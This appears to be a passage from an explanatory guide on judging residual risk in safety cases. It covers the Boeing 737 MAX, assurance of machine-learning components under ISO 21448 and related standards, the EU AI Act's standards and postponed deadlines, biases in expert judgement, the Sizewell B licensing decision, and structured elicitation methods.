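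The Boeing 737 MAX shows that software can meet its requirements and still make an aircraft unsafe. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight control function relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. The sensor gave false readings, and the function repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it quickly, and the regulator had accepted the aircraft as safe. Bishop and colleagues cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident to show how badly an accepted safety assessment can occasionally be wrong. They want companies and regulators to study how often such assessments have failed, and by how much, because readers who see only the successes can't tell how far to trust the next one.

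The record also comes mostly from systems that survived. Some projects never reach certification, and manufacturers correct many faults soon after a product enters service, so most of the accumulated hours come from corrected versions. A newly installed shutdown system has not yet had its early faults corrected in this way. Rushby and colleagues argue that aviation certification in practice depends on gradual deployment. An aircraft type may make only about a thousand test flights before certification, while a successful type may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights. But the first approval needs to justify confidence only in a small fleet over the first months, and each period without failures then supports confidence in the next. The good record is therefore a result of both the standard and this gradual deployment.

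People outside the software also deserve some of the credit. The pilot of the Boeing 777 with the failed motion sensor disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, but an automatic shutdown system may have nobody to step in. Graydon and Holloway also point out that careful developers may cause both conformity and safety. If so, a careless team that satisfied the same assessor could not expect the same results.

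New technology further weakens the record as evidence. Software that handles more functions, runs on more complex processors and exchanges data with more systems has more ways to fail than the software behind most of the accumulated hours. Rushby cites the closer integration of aircraft with ground-based air traffic systems as an example, and thinks new methods of checking software raise the same kind of difficulty. A developer who replaces some tests with static analysis may well improve the product, but can no longer rely on the record of products tested in the old way.

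### Questions for a case that says "developed to SIL 3"

A reviewer who finds only this phrase in a safety case can ask the author:

- *What exactly did the team develop to SIL 3?* The answer should make clear whether this includes the plant's own program as well as the controller, and identify the version that the plant will run and the edition of the standard.
- *Which recommended techniques did the team leave out, and who agreed?* Two projects can both conform after using quite different methods. The reviewer should see the reasons for each omission, and what the assessor examined before accepting them.
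- *Who checked that the requirements are safe?* Since conformity gives little assurance of this, values such as the trip pressure and the response time need separate support from people who understand the process.
- *What failure figure does the author take from the SIL?* If the answer is "none", the phrase supports only the claim that the team took proper care. If there is a figure, the author should state the second premise and defend it.
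- *Which systems are in the record that supports this figure?* Ask how many hours or demands they completed, how users reported failures, and how closely the systems resemble this one. A record from simple valve controllers is weak evidence for a controller that receives its settings over a network.
- *What happens if the software fails anyway?* An EPRI report on digital equipment in nuclear plants stresses defensive design as well as good process. A mechanical relief valve would still protect the shutdown system's operators if the second premise turned out to be false.
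- *Would the top claim survive without the SIL?* For the shutdown system it just about would, thanks to the 10,000 simulated demands. Without such a test, the whole software figure would depend on the standard.

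## Follow the newer standards for machine learning

The shutdown system's program compares a pressure reading with a fixed limit. Suppose the plant's engineers replaced the program with a neural network that predicts dangerous pressure a minute ahead from temperatures, flows and valve positions. The network might prevent more accidents, but the team could no longer rely on IEC 61508's list of software methods to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

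### Where the established chain breaks

Most of those methods check a program against its specification. The old program's specification fitted into one sentence, but engineers use machine learning for tasks that are harder to specify. A requirement such as "brake for pedestrians" doesn't settle what a car should do about a child on a sledge, or a bus with a life-size photograph of a person on its side. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. The gap widens when a machine takes over decisions from a person, because the machine, unlike a driver, doesn't understand the purpose of the rule.

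A trained model also always makes some errors. The argument for SIL 3 software is that careful development has made mistakes in the program negligible, but a model that recognises 99.5 percent of pedestrians misses one in 200 even when it has been developed carefully. Retraining may correct some of these errors and introduce others.

Another problem is that the prescribed methods, such as coding rules and static analysis, check only the code that runs the network, and that code mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and there may be millions of them. A single test image can exercise almost every line of the code, so full test coverage shows very little about how the network will handle other images.

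Burton and Herd describe what the developer has to show instead as a contract. For every input i,

if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

Here A is the set of assumptions, such as a clean camera lens, M(i) is the model's output for input i, and G is what the developer guarantees about that output, for example that it locates every hazardous object to within 20 cm. No realistic model satisfies the contract every time, so a model counts as acceptably safe if the probability that G holds, given that A holds, meets the acceptance criterion. That probability has to reflect how often each input occurs in use. Testers often can't check the guarantee directly, so they measure properties such as recall and argue that if the values are good, the guarantee is likely to hold.

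### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, applies this kind of reasoning to a whole function. It covers harm from a function that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, whereas ISO 26262 deals with faults. This subject is called the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the function, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver watching a film while the car steers.

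For a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, the developers first describe the function and where it will operate, such as city streets at up to 50 km/h. They then identify the hazards, such as braking too late or for no reason, and judge how severe the harm could be and whether the people involved could avoid it. If a hazard could cause harm that people can't generally avoid, the developers set an acceptance criterion, which for this car might be one missed pedestrian in 50,000 encounters.

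They then look for triggering conditions. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The developers try to find as many unknown hazardous scenarios as they can and to make the known ones safe. If they find that low sun blinds the camera, they can add a radar, retrain the model, or switch the function off in those conditions and warn the driver.

Next, the developers test the known scenarios. Suppose low sun affects 1 percent of encounters, and the improved car still misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in those conditions. That adds one miss per 100,000 encounters overall. The criterion allows one miss per 50,000, so if low sun is the only known problem, one miss per 100,000 is left for problems they haven't thought of.

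They can't test unknown scenarios individually, so they drive or simulate a large and realistic sample of traffic. They need about 300,000 encounters without a miss from an unknown cause to support that limit at 95 percent confidence, by the calculation used for the shutdown system. They should expect about three misses from low sun in that run, so somebody has to decide whether each miss had a known cause or a new one. If the cause is new, they add it to the list and improve the car. They then have to repeat the run or explain why the earlier results still apply to the changed model.

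Finally, the developers judge whether the residual risk is low enough for release, and they keep looking for new triggering conditions once the car is on sale. For a trained model, this chain can give a reader a tested failure rate, which the SIL chain did not give for software.

One weakness in the chain, which *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) points out, is that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for the unknown triggering conditions that remain. Burton and McDermid think some will always remain in a complex environment. Combinations of circumstances are the hardest to predict. For example, engineers might test low sun and wet roads separately but never discover that the two together prevent the system from detecting a white van.

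Burton and McDermid also doubt that a single rate can describe the risk. European rules on automated driving mention a target of one hazardous event in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this at 95 percent confidence would take 30 million hours without such an event, or about 80 years for 100 test cars that each drive ten hours a day. The cars would meet many kinds of traffic in that time, and both the traffic and the software would change. They therefore recommend choosing several risk indicators before release, with baselines from similar systems where possible, and tracking them in operation. Under one proposal they describe, one regulator would approve an initial safety case and a second would compare the accident rate in use with the target. This would produce better evidence, but other road users would bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

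### What the other documents add

Several other documents cover parts of the argument that ISO 21448 leaves open. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) and SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) are guidance from the University of York, and the others come from standards bodies.

| Document | What it adds | How safe is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
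| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety properties of AI in road vehicles, and an argument that connects them to the risk | No unreasonable risk, without a general figure |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Guidance on designing and validating a whole automated driving system | The developer chooses and justifies a criterion |
| UL 4600 | Criteria for judging whether a safety case for an autonomous product is acceptable | The safety case must define it |
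| AMLAS | A process and argument patterns for a machine-learning component | Follows from the safety requirements of the system around it |
| SACE | A process and argument patterns for the whole autonomous system in its surroundings | The developer defines it for the system's setting |

None of these standards sets a single level of risk for all products. A committee could hardly choose one figure for both a warehouse robot and a robotaxi, but without one, a developer can conform to any of the standards and still promise very little about risk.

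The standards make it harder to present a collection of test reports as a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* cites ISO/PAS 8800 to support having a separate argument that explains how each piece of work helps to avoid unreasonable risk. The same paper notes that UL 4600 provides criteria for assessing a safety case but no process for building one. According to Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, a developer can use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI part of a safety case and then assess the whole case with UL 4600. They warn that even a team that follows such guidance can hardly be sure its argument is strong enough or that an outside assessor will accept it.

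In AMLAS, a developer works through six stages, from defining the component's role and safety requirements, through data, training and testing, to installing the model in the system. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. Wolny and colleagues report that Kläs and colleagues found a problem with how AMLAS breaks down a claim of sufficient safety. Over many steps, it is divided into claims such as "the training data are of sufficient quality" and "the model is sufficiently correct". But how good the data must be depends on the rest of the argument, so a reviewer can't settle each claim separately. Kläs and colleagues proposed their separate branch for a numerical target partly to avoid this problem.

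Standards would offer less help with the neural network at the invented plant than with one in a car. Wolny and colleagues found that safety cases are rare in machinery manufacturing, and that IEC 61508 and a newer report on AI from the group that maintains it don't cover them. A German application rule, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, covers AI and autonomous systems in all sectors, and the safety case is one of its core concepts. But Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed example of a safety case for AI in machinery that a manufacturer could follow.

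### From a vehicle target to a model metric

Engineers have to make several assumptions to turn a target for a vehicle into a target for a model, and the result can depend almost entirely on those assumptions.

Suppose the developers of an automated car adopt the target of one hazardous event in 10 million hours, and allow missed pedestrians to cause a fifth of these events, or one in 50 million hours. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once in ten hours, it may miss at most one in 5 million pedestrians. The camera takes ten images while there is still time to brake, and the car brakes if the model finds the pedestrian in any of them.

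The developers now need the highest acceptable miss rate per image, m. If the misses are independent, the car fails only when ten separate misses coincide:

m^10 = 1/5,000,000, which gives m ≈ 0.21

The model could then miss the pedestrian in one image out of five. But if a model that misses a pedestrian in one image also misses them in the other nine, the ten images are no better than one, and m must be 1 in 5 million. The two requirements differ by a factor of about a million, although the target for the vehicle is the same.

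The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Engineers can estimate it by counting how often misses occur in long runs, but the runs that matter most are too rare to count easily. The one-fifth share is also a judgement, and the rate of once in ten hours may be one too. Burton and Herd add that developers should also base their choice of metrics on an understanding of how the model is likely to fail, which may only become clear in testing or use. A safety case that reports "recall above 99 percent, as required" should therefore also show how the team worked out the 99 percent.

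### Declaring the list of scenarios complete

No test can prove that a list of triggering conditions is complete, but engineers can estimate how much is missing with a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. They divide the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once by the total number of events. If many kinds have occurred only once, there are probably more that haven't occurred yet.

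Suppose a test fleet has recorded 2,000 late brakings, and 30 kinds of cause appear only once. The estimate is that 30/2,000, or 1.5 percent, of future late brakings will have a cause that isn't on the list. This gives readers a number where the safety case might otherwise contain only the experts' judgement that the list is complete.

The number still depends on how the experts sort the events. "Low sun on a wet road" and "headlights reflected in a shop window" may each count as a cause seen only once, but not if the experts file both under "glare". Broader categories might reduce the 30 to 10 and the estimate to 0.5 percent without making the car any safer. The estimate also assumes that future traffic resembles the test drives, and it doesn't measure how much harm the missing causes could do, which might range from braking a tenth of a second late to not braking at all.

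### Waymo's safety case approach

In 2023 Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published the company's approach to organising such an argument. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which Waymo breaks down into acceptance criteria that it can evaluate before it releases new software.

The approach divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle and its equipment, such as a failed steering computer. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist while everything on board is working. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stopped robotaxi blocking an ambulance. A single crash rate could hide the differences between them, because a company might have excellent collision figures but no good plan for a car that stops in front of a fire station.

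Waymo also reassesses safety throughout the life of the service. Before release, it has to rely on predictions from simulation, test tracks and earlier driving. Once the cars are carrying passengers, it can compare those predictions with what happens on the road and use the comparison when it approves the next version.

The third part of the approach is a credibility assessment, in which reviewers examine whether the argument justifies the top claim and whether the supporting evidence can be trusted. If a simulator predicts few injuries, for example, they need to know how well it reproduces real crashes. The assessment makes such judgements visible, but people at the company still have to decide how much credibility is enough.

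Waymo published the method but not a complete safety case with its evidence, so an outsider can't use it to calculate the residual risk of a particular release. Partial disclosure is common in the industry. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* finds that manufacturers' public safety reports often leave the line of argument implicit. Another company, Aurora, has published its argument's structure as a tree, but without the evidence for the claims.

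### The EU AI Act: "judged to be acceptable"

*Article 9* of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that the residual risk from each hazard in a high-risk AI system, and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". High-risk systems include certain safety components of products and AI for uses such as hiring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must add other controls for the remaining risks where appropriate, and give users the necessary information.

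This requirement covers more than many safety cases do, because a provider has to consider the overall risk as well as each hazard. But the article gives no figure for an acceptable risk. For some systems the overall risk will also be very hard to quantify, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and there is no obvious way to add the risk of an unfair rejection to the risk of an injury.

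The Act relies on harmonised standards for the details. The Commission requests these European standards and then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to use them, but authorities presume that a system that meets them complies with the legal requirements they cover. Wolny and colleagues object that neither the AI Act nor the EU's Machinery Regulation contains an argument for why a product that meets the legal requirements is safe. A safety case that goes from "we met the standard" to "we complied with the law" to "the system is safe" must therefore justify both steps, and the legal presumption helps only with the first.

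Most of the standards are still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard, EN 18286. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, describes it as a standard for a provider's quality management system. The standard covers matters such as documentation and control over the life of a product, so a provider can follow it well and still have a model that misses too many pedestrians.

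The draft standard prEN 18228, on risk management, deals most directly with residual risk. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, collected public comments on it until 11 November. In DIN's summary, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider who looks up what the law means by "acceptable" will therefore have to rely on their own criteria, and so will still decide how much risk other people must accept. Having such criteria is better than having none, because an assessor can at least check whether the provider chose them before seeing the test results and then kept to them.

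The standards committees therefore have considerable influence over how companies make these decisions. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in their work. The Commission wants them to work faster, and The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports an October proposal to set clearer deadlines and clarify when "common specifications" can be used in place of standards that aren't ready.

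### New dates and the Machinery Regulation

The EU postponed the rules that depend on the standards because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until those dates, the duty to judge the residual risk acceptable doesn't apply to these systems.

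The same law changed how the AI Act applies to machinery, which matters for the mobile robot that watches for pedestrians' hand signals. Its manufacturer would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these will apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft were already under a similar arrangement.

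In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. They fear that workers will have to wait two years for safeguards against such accidents, and stress that a standard cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

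The wait comes mainly from the postponement, since the AI Act's own rules for products now also start on 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation will apply to machinery with AI from 20 January 2027, and Wolny and colleagues note that its general duty to consider foreseeable risks covers built-in AI. However, the regulation's explicit provisions on machine learning cover only systems that continue to learn after they are sold, so they would not apply to the forklift's model if it stays fixed after training.

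During the transition, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption that high-risk AI in a machine meets the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements. In late 2026 that means using EN 18286. The forklift's manufacturer could use this standard to organise its work, but would still have to decide how often the brake may fail to recognise a person and find evidence that it fails no more often than that.

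## Examine the expert judgements

Every step so far has involved expert judgement. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw et al., 2014) cites a survey in which expert judgement was the most common way of assessing safety evidence. A reviewer therefore has to find the judgements in a safety case and decide how far to trust each one.

### Missing data and missing arguments

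*Formalism and judgement in assurance cases* (Strigini, 2004) describes two uses of expert judgement. Judgement can replace missing data, as when nobody has recorded how often a valve sticks and an engineer estimates it. It can also replace a missing argument, as when an assessor concludes from test results, code analysis and development records that the software is good enough. More data would not settle the matter in the second case, because there is no accepted rule for combining the three kinds of evidence.

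| Where judgement enters | At the invented plant | What it mainly replaces |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | One missed shutdown in ten kills the operator | Data |
| Realism of the tests | The simulated demands resemble real ones | Data |
| Completeness of the hazard list | The specialists have overlooked no serious hazard | An argument |
| Weighing unlike evidence | Static analysis and SIL 3 development add to the test result | An argument |
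| Final acceptance | The remaining risk is low enough to start the plant | An argument |

If a judgement replaces data, a reviewer can ask how the expert's earlier estimates compared with later records, and the plant can start keeping its own records. If it replaces an argument, the reviewer can ask the expert to spell out the reasoning. Strigini points out that an expert who did this fully would no longer need to appeal to judgement, because others could check the reasoning. Some judgement always remains, because someone has to accept each step of an argument, and asking for further arguments to support each step would never end. He objects that safety cases tend to invoke judgement on the hardest questions, where there is least evidence that it is accurate.

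Final acceptance also involves deciding how much risk other people should bear. A valve expert has no special authority on that, so the safety case should keep the expert's estimate of the risk separate from the decision to accept it.

### How well experts judge

An assessor is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the statements they make with 90 percent confidence turn out to be true. Most people are overconfident. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviews the research and describes an experiment in which expert engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would collapse. Their predictions formed two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95 percent limits of both groups. In another experiment, software engineers believed that they found more bugs by testing programs than by reading them,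 but they found more by reading, according to the experimenters' log.

Weather forecasters are a well-known exception. They make frequent forecasts and soon learn whether they were right, and their employers score them and link the scores to pay and promotion. Specialists in horse racing are also well calibrated. Studies of bankers, clinical psychologists and civil engineers suggest that, without this kind of feedback, knowledge of the subject does not prevent overconfidence.

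Safety assessors rarely get such feedback. Suppose an assessor has approved twenty products as extremely safe and none has had an accident. This is only weak evidence that the products are extremely safe, because if each had had a 1 in 100 chance of an accident by now, there would still be an 82 percent chance of no accidents.

Experts are more dependable at some tasks than at others. Strigini expects them to be fairly good at finding design errors, because they recognise signs of trouble they have seen before, but less likely to notice that something is missing. He also thinks it more reasonable to trust an expert who says a system will miss a very strict target than one who says it will meet it. The first expert has probably seen projects fall short, but hardly anyone can have watched several new systems demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

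Given these findings, a reviewer needs a specific reason to trust an expert, such as a record of accurate estimates on similar questions. The findings don't show that a particular expert is wrong. Many of the experiments used lay people, and Strigini says his choice of sources favours a pessimistic view. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has also argued that people reason much better about counts, such as "8 out of 40 simulators", than about probabilities.

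### Anchoring and confirmation bias

People often estimate a quantity by starting from a number they already have and adjusting it, and they usually adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. In a safety case, everyone has already seen the target. An assessor who reads "pfd no more than 1 in 1,000" before looking at the evidence may well arrive at a figure close to it. Strigini suspects that even weakly supported opinions can act as anchors, and that they become reference points in negotiations between developer and regulator. Managers may then be more confident in a figure than the engineers who produced it are.

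Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and notice evidence for what one already believes. People who write safety cases are especially prone to it because their task is to find support for the claim that the system is safe. The review of the Nimrod crash found that people working on the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about thirty years. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases but consider this one credible.

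Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep confirmation bias out. He also describes an experiment on whether the notation affects the structure of the argument. The software company BlackBerry QNX refers to "some evidence" that GSN diagrams lead to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to argue that the system is safe. Its remedy is to prepare a second argument that the system is unsafe. There is less direct evidence about the bias in safety cases than about the bias in general, but asking somebody to make this second argument costs little compared with a test campaign.

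### Disagreement between assessors

Two competent people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 and were within one level on 29. Most of their disagreements were about controls, such as vulnerability scanning, that were documented but had no evidence of enforcement. Whether a one-level difference matters depends on the scale, and on the SIL scale it means a factor of ten.

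The disagreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where three experts rated AI responses in tests of mental health safety. Only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. Averaging the ratings helped only a little. For one important factor, boundaries and ethical disclaimers, reliability rose from 0.09 for a single expert to 0.22 for the average of all three, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts had different views of what an AI system should do in such a conversation, so the average did not represent any one expert's view.

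Nair and colleagues found in earlier interviews that safety experts also differ substantially in how they assess evidence. Experienced assessors often formed an overall opinion first and identified their reasons only when the interviewers questioned them further. These reasons included who had produced the evidence and with which techniques. Two assessors who call a test report "adequate" may therefore have quite different reasons for doing so.

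### What "fair chance" and "very low" hide

People can easily agree on words such as "adequate" and "very low" without noticing that they mean different things by them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The general responsible for the wording later said it had meant odds of about three to one against. President Kennedy approved the plan, and the invasion failed.

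Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office of estimates, gives another example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His office had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

The same thing could easily happen at the invented plant. Suppose three engineers agree there is a "very low" chance that the simulator leaves out an important kind of demand. One means 1 in 10, another 1 in 100 and the third 1 in 10,000. The minutes will record a unanimous judgement, although the engineer who meant 1 in 10 would probably want more tests if asked.

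Readers can misinterpret a label even when a table defines it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues studied the defined terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers' interpretations often differed from the official ranges even when they could look them up, but came closer when the numbers appeared in the sentence itself. An author should therefore write "very low (1 to 3 percent)" each time, and collect each expert's number before the group chooses a word.

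### The most likely value and the expected value

An expert who gives a single number usually gives the value that seems most likely. For a decision about risk, the assessor needs the expected value, which is the average of all the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an assessor thinks a system's pfd is probably 0.003, but sees a 10 percent chance of a serious mistake that would make it 0.1. The expected pfd is then

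0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0127

The assessor's most likely value for the probability of failure on demand falls within SIL 2 (0.001 to 0.01), but the expected value is in SIL 1. The expected value is the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked this out for an assessor with a continuous range of beliefs. They used a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the pfd follows a bell curve. This suits a small pfd, which may be far higher than the assessor thinks but can't be below zero. If σ is the spread of the bell curve, the expected value exceeds the most likely value by a factor of e^(1.5σ²). In each row below, the assessor considers 0.003 the most likely pfd:

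| Spread σ | Confidence that the system is SIL 2 or better | Expected pfd | Band of the expected pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 99 percent | 0.004 | SIL 2 |
| 0.90 | 67 percent | 0.01 | Boundary of SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| 1.2 | 42 percent | 0.026 | SIL 1 |

An assessor who is less than about 67 percent confident in SIL 2 should therefore expect SIL 1 performance, even if SIL 2 seems most likely. IEC 61508 calls for 70 percent confidence in some hardware failure data, barely above this threshold. The threshold depends on the choice of distribution, but Bloomfield and colleagues found little difference when they repeated some of the calculations with another lopsided distribution.

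They also ran an exercise to see whether experts' beliefs are lopsided. Twelve experts from several European countries judged the pfd of a safety function in four phases. They gave a first judgement after a 20-minute presentation, and a second after each could ask privately for more information. The organisers then showed everyone all the additional information, and finally the experts discussed their judgements in a Delphi phase.

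Three of the twelve experts were doubters, who gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that it was SIL 2 or better, yet their expected pfd was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. So even a fairly confident group can have enough doubt to move the expected value to the edge of a band. The exercise covered only one system, whose true pfd was unknown, so it could not show whether the doubters or the majority were more accurate.

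Bloomfield and colleagues think their analysis supports assessors' common practice of treating a system as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2. They suggest lowering the claim by about two levels when a case relies mainly on process compliance and expert judgement. For the shutdown system, this would mean claiming only SIL 1 for the software if the only support for it was that it had been developed to SIL 3. The two-level reduction is a proposal and is not based on data about how such systems performed.

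Testing can be better than lowering the claim. In the example with a 10 percent chance of a serious mistake, a system with a pfd of 0.1 would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 realistic demands. After 100 such demands without a failure, the assessor could practically rule out that value, and the expected pfd would drop from 0.0127 to about 0.003.

### Sizewell B

British regulators had to decide how much to believe an expert claim about software when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Littlewood reports that the station needed a protection system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10 million. The original plan was to achieve this with a computerised primary system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and a hard-wired secondary system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000.

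The nuclear inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing, according to a ministerial answer in the UK parliamentary record (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The safety case offered evidence of all these kinds, but turning it into a figure took extensive expert judgement. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, reported that both systems met their requirements. Analysts had assigned rates to common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several redundant parts, and these rates, not the assessed rate of random failures, limited the claim. Some outside specialists were unconvinced. The Independent reported a letter that called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines.

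The regulators were not confident enough that the software had a pfd of 1 in 10,000, but would accept 1 in 1,000. This left the whole protection system a factor of ten short of its target of 1 in 10 million. Experts then judged the secondary system to be ten times better than they had thought, with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The product of the two pfds was again 1 in 10 million, and the station received its licence.

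Littlewood calls the regulators honest and extremely competent, and the new figure for the secondary system may have been correct. But it was exactly the figure the station needed, so a reviewer would want to know what new evidence led to it. The multiplication also assumes that the two systems fail independently, and it applies only to faults that both systems cover. Hansard (1989) records that the designers intended the primary system to protect against all faults, but the secondary system only against "the less unlikely" ones. The station would have depended on the software alone for the rarest faults.

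Littlewood mainly asks how confident the regulators were in the figure of 1 in 1,000 and, if they were 90 percent confident, how they accounted for the other 10 percent. His impression is that they had some confidence in 1 in 10,000 but not enough, so they lowered the claim to 1 in 1,000 and treated it as true. The 2007 analysis partly supports lowering the claim, because a weaker claim allows for the software being worse than it seems, but whether it allows for enough depends on the size of the doubt.

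By 2007 nobody had reported a software failure at Sizewell B, which is reassuring but hardly tests the judgement. Even at five demands a year, twelve years of operation would give only 60 demands. Without a failure, that is enough to support a pfd below about 1 in 20 at 95 percent confidence. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) mentions extensive statistical testing after licensing. Such testing can provide far more demands, provided that they represent real operation.

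*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, recommended that guidance should make the level of confidence in a risk assessment part of an adequate safety case. It also recommended that the people involved in licensing Sizewell B record their experience while they still remembered it. Other high-risk industries face the same difficulty. A research review for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, found that their methods for giving credit for software reliability are typically no more advanced than the nuclear industry's.

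### Ways to get better judgements

Structured elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining estimates from experts and recording their reasons. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* found that the many existing guidelines often conflict and that almost none of the choices they recommend has empirical support. It favours questioning experts individually about observable quantities. At the plant, an analyst could ask "In how many of the next 100 demands will a pressure sensor be faulty?" instead of "How realistic is the simulator?"

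Each expert gives an estimate alone, before seeing anyone else's figure and ideally before seeing the target. The support for this comes mainly from research on anchoring. Separate estimates also preserve disagreements that a meeting might hide, such as the split between the three doubters and the other nine experts in the 2007 exercise.

Asking an expert for a range instead of a single figure shows how unsure the expert is, but the wording of the question affects the range's width. Strigini reports that people give ranges that are too narrow when an analyst asks for the values at the ends. They tend to give wider ones if the analyst names several values and asks how likely the true figure is to exceed each. For the faulty sensors, these values might be 1, 5 and 20 percent of demands. Asking experts why they might be wrong also reduces overconfidence, but only partly. Training with feedback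 has worked in experiments and in some professions.

In a **Delphi** process, experts give their estimates, usually anonymously, then see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Some researchers now use language models as the panel. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. These results are encouraging, but most such experiments used questions far easier to check than the pfd of a new system.

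Agreement after several rounds may also come from a shared mistake. Strigini warns that combining opinions mathematically doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share either. He quotes the risk analyst Stan Kaplan's advice to "weigh evidence, not experts", and prefers to have experts criticise each other's reasoning.

**Scoring on known answers.** Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty. The analyst mixes the real questions with "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives a median and a range they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the answer.

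An expert who answers 20 seed questions should capture about 18 of the answers. One who captures only 10 is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would capture 10 or fewer only about once in 140,000 such tests. Cooke's calibration score measures this mismatch between expected and actual captures. A second score, the information score, rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well with ranges too wide to be useful. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and experts with very poor calibration can get a weight of zero.

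In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80 percent of the seed questions and checked the results on the rest. On a measure combining calibration and informativeness, the weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. Its estimates were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated on the new questions. This is better evidence than most elicitation methods have, although it comes partly from the method's inventor.

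The method works only if the seed questions resemble the real question. For the simulator, an analyst could draw them from records of demands at similar plants. Seed questions for the chance that a new program contains a fatal flaw would be much harder to find, and an expert who is good at predicting sensor faults may not be good at estimating that chance.

### Record a judgement of 95 percent

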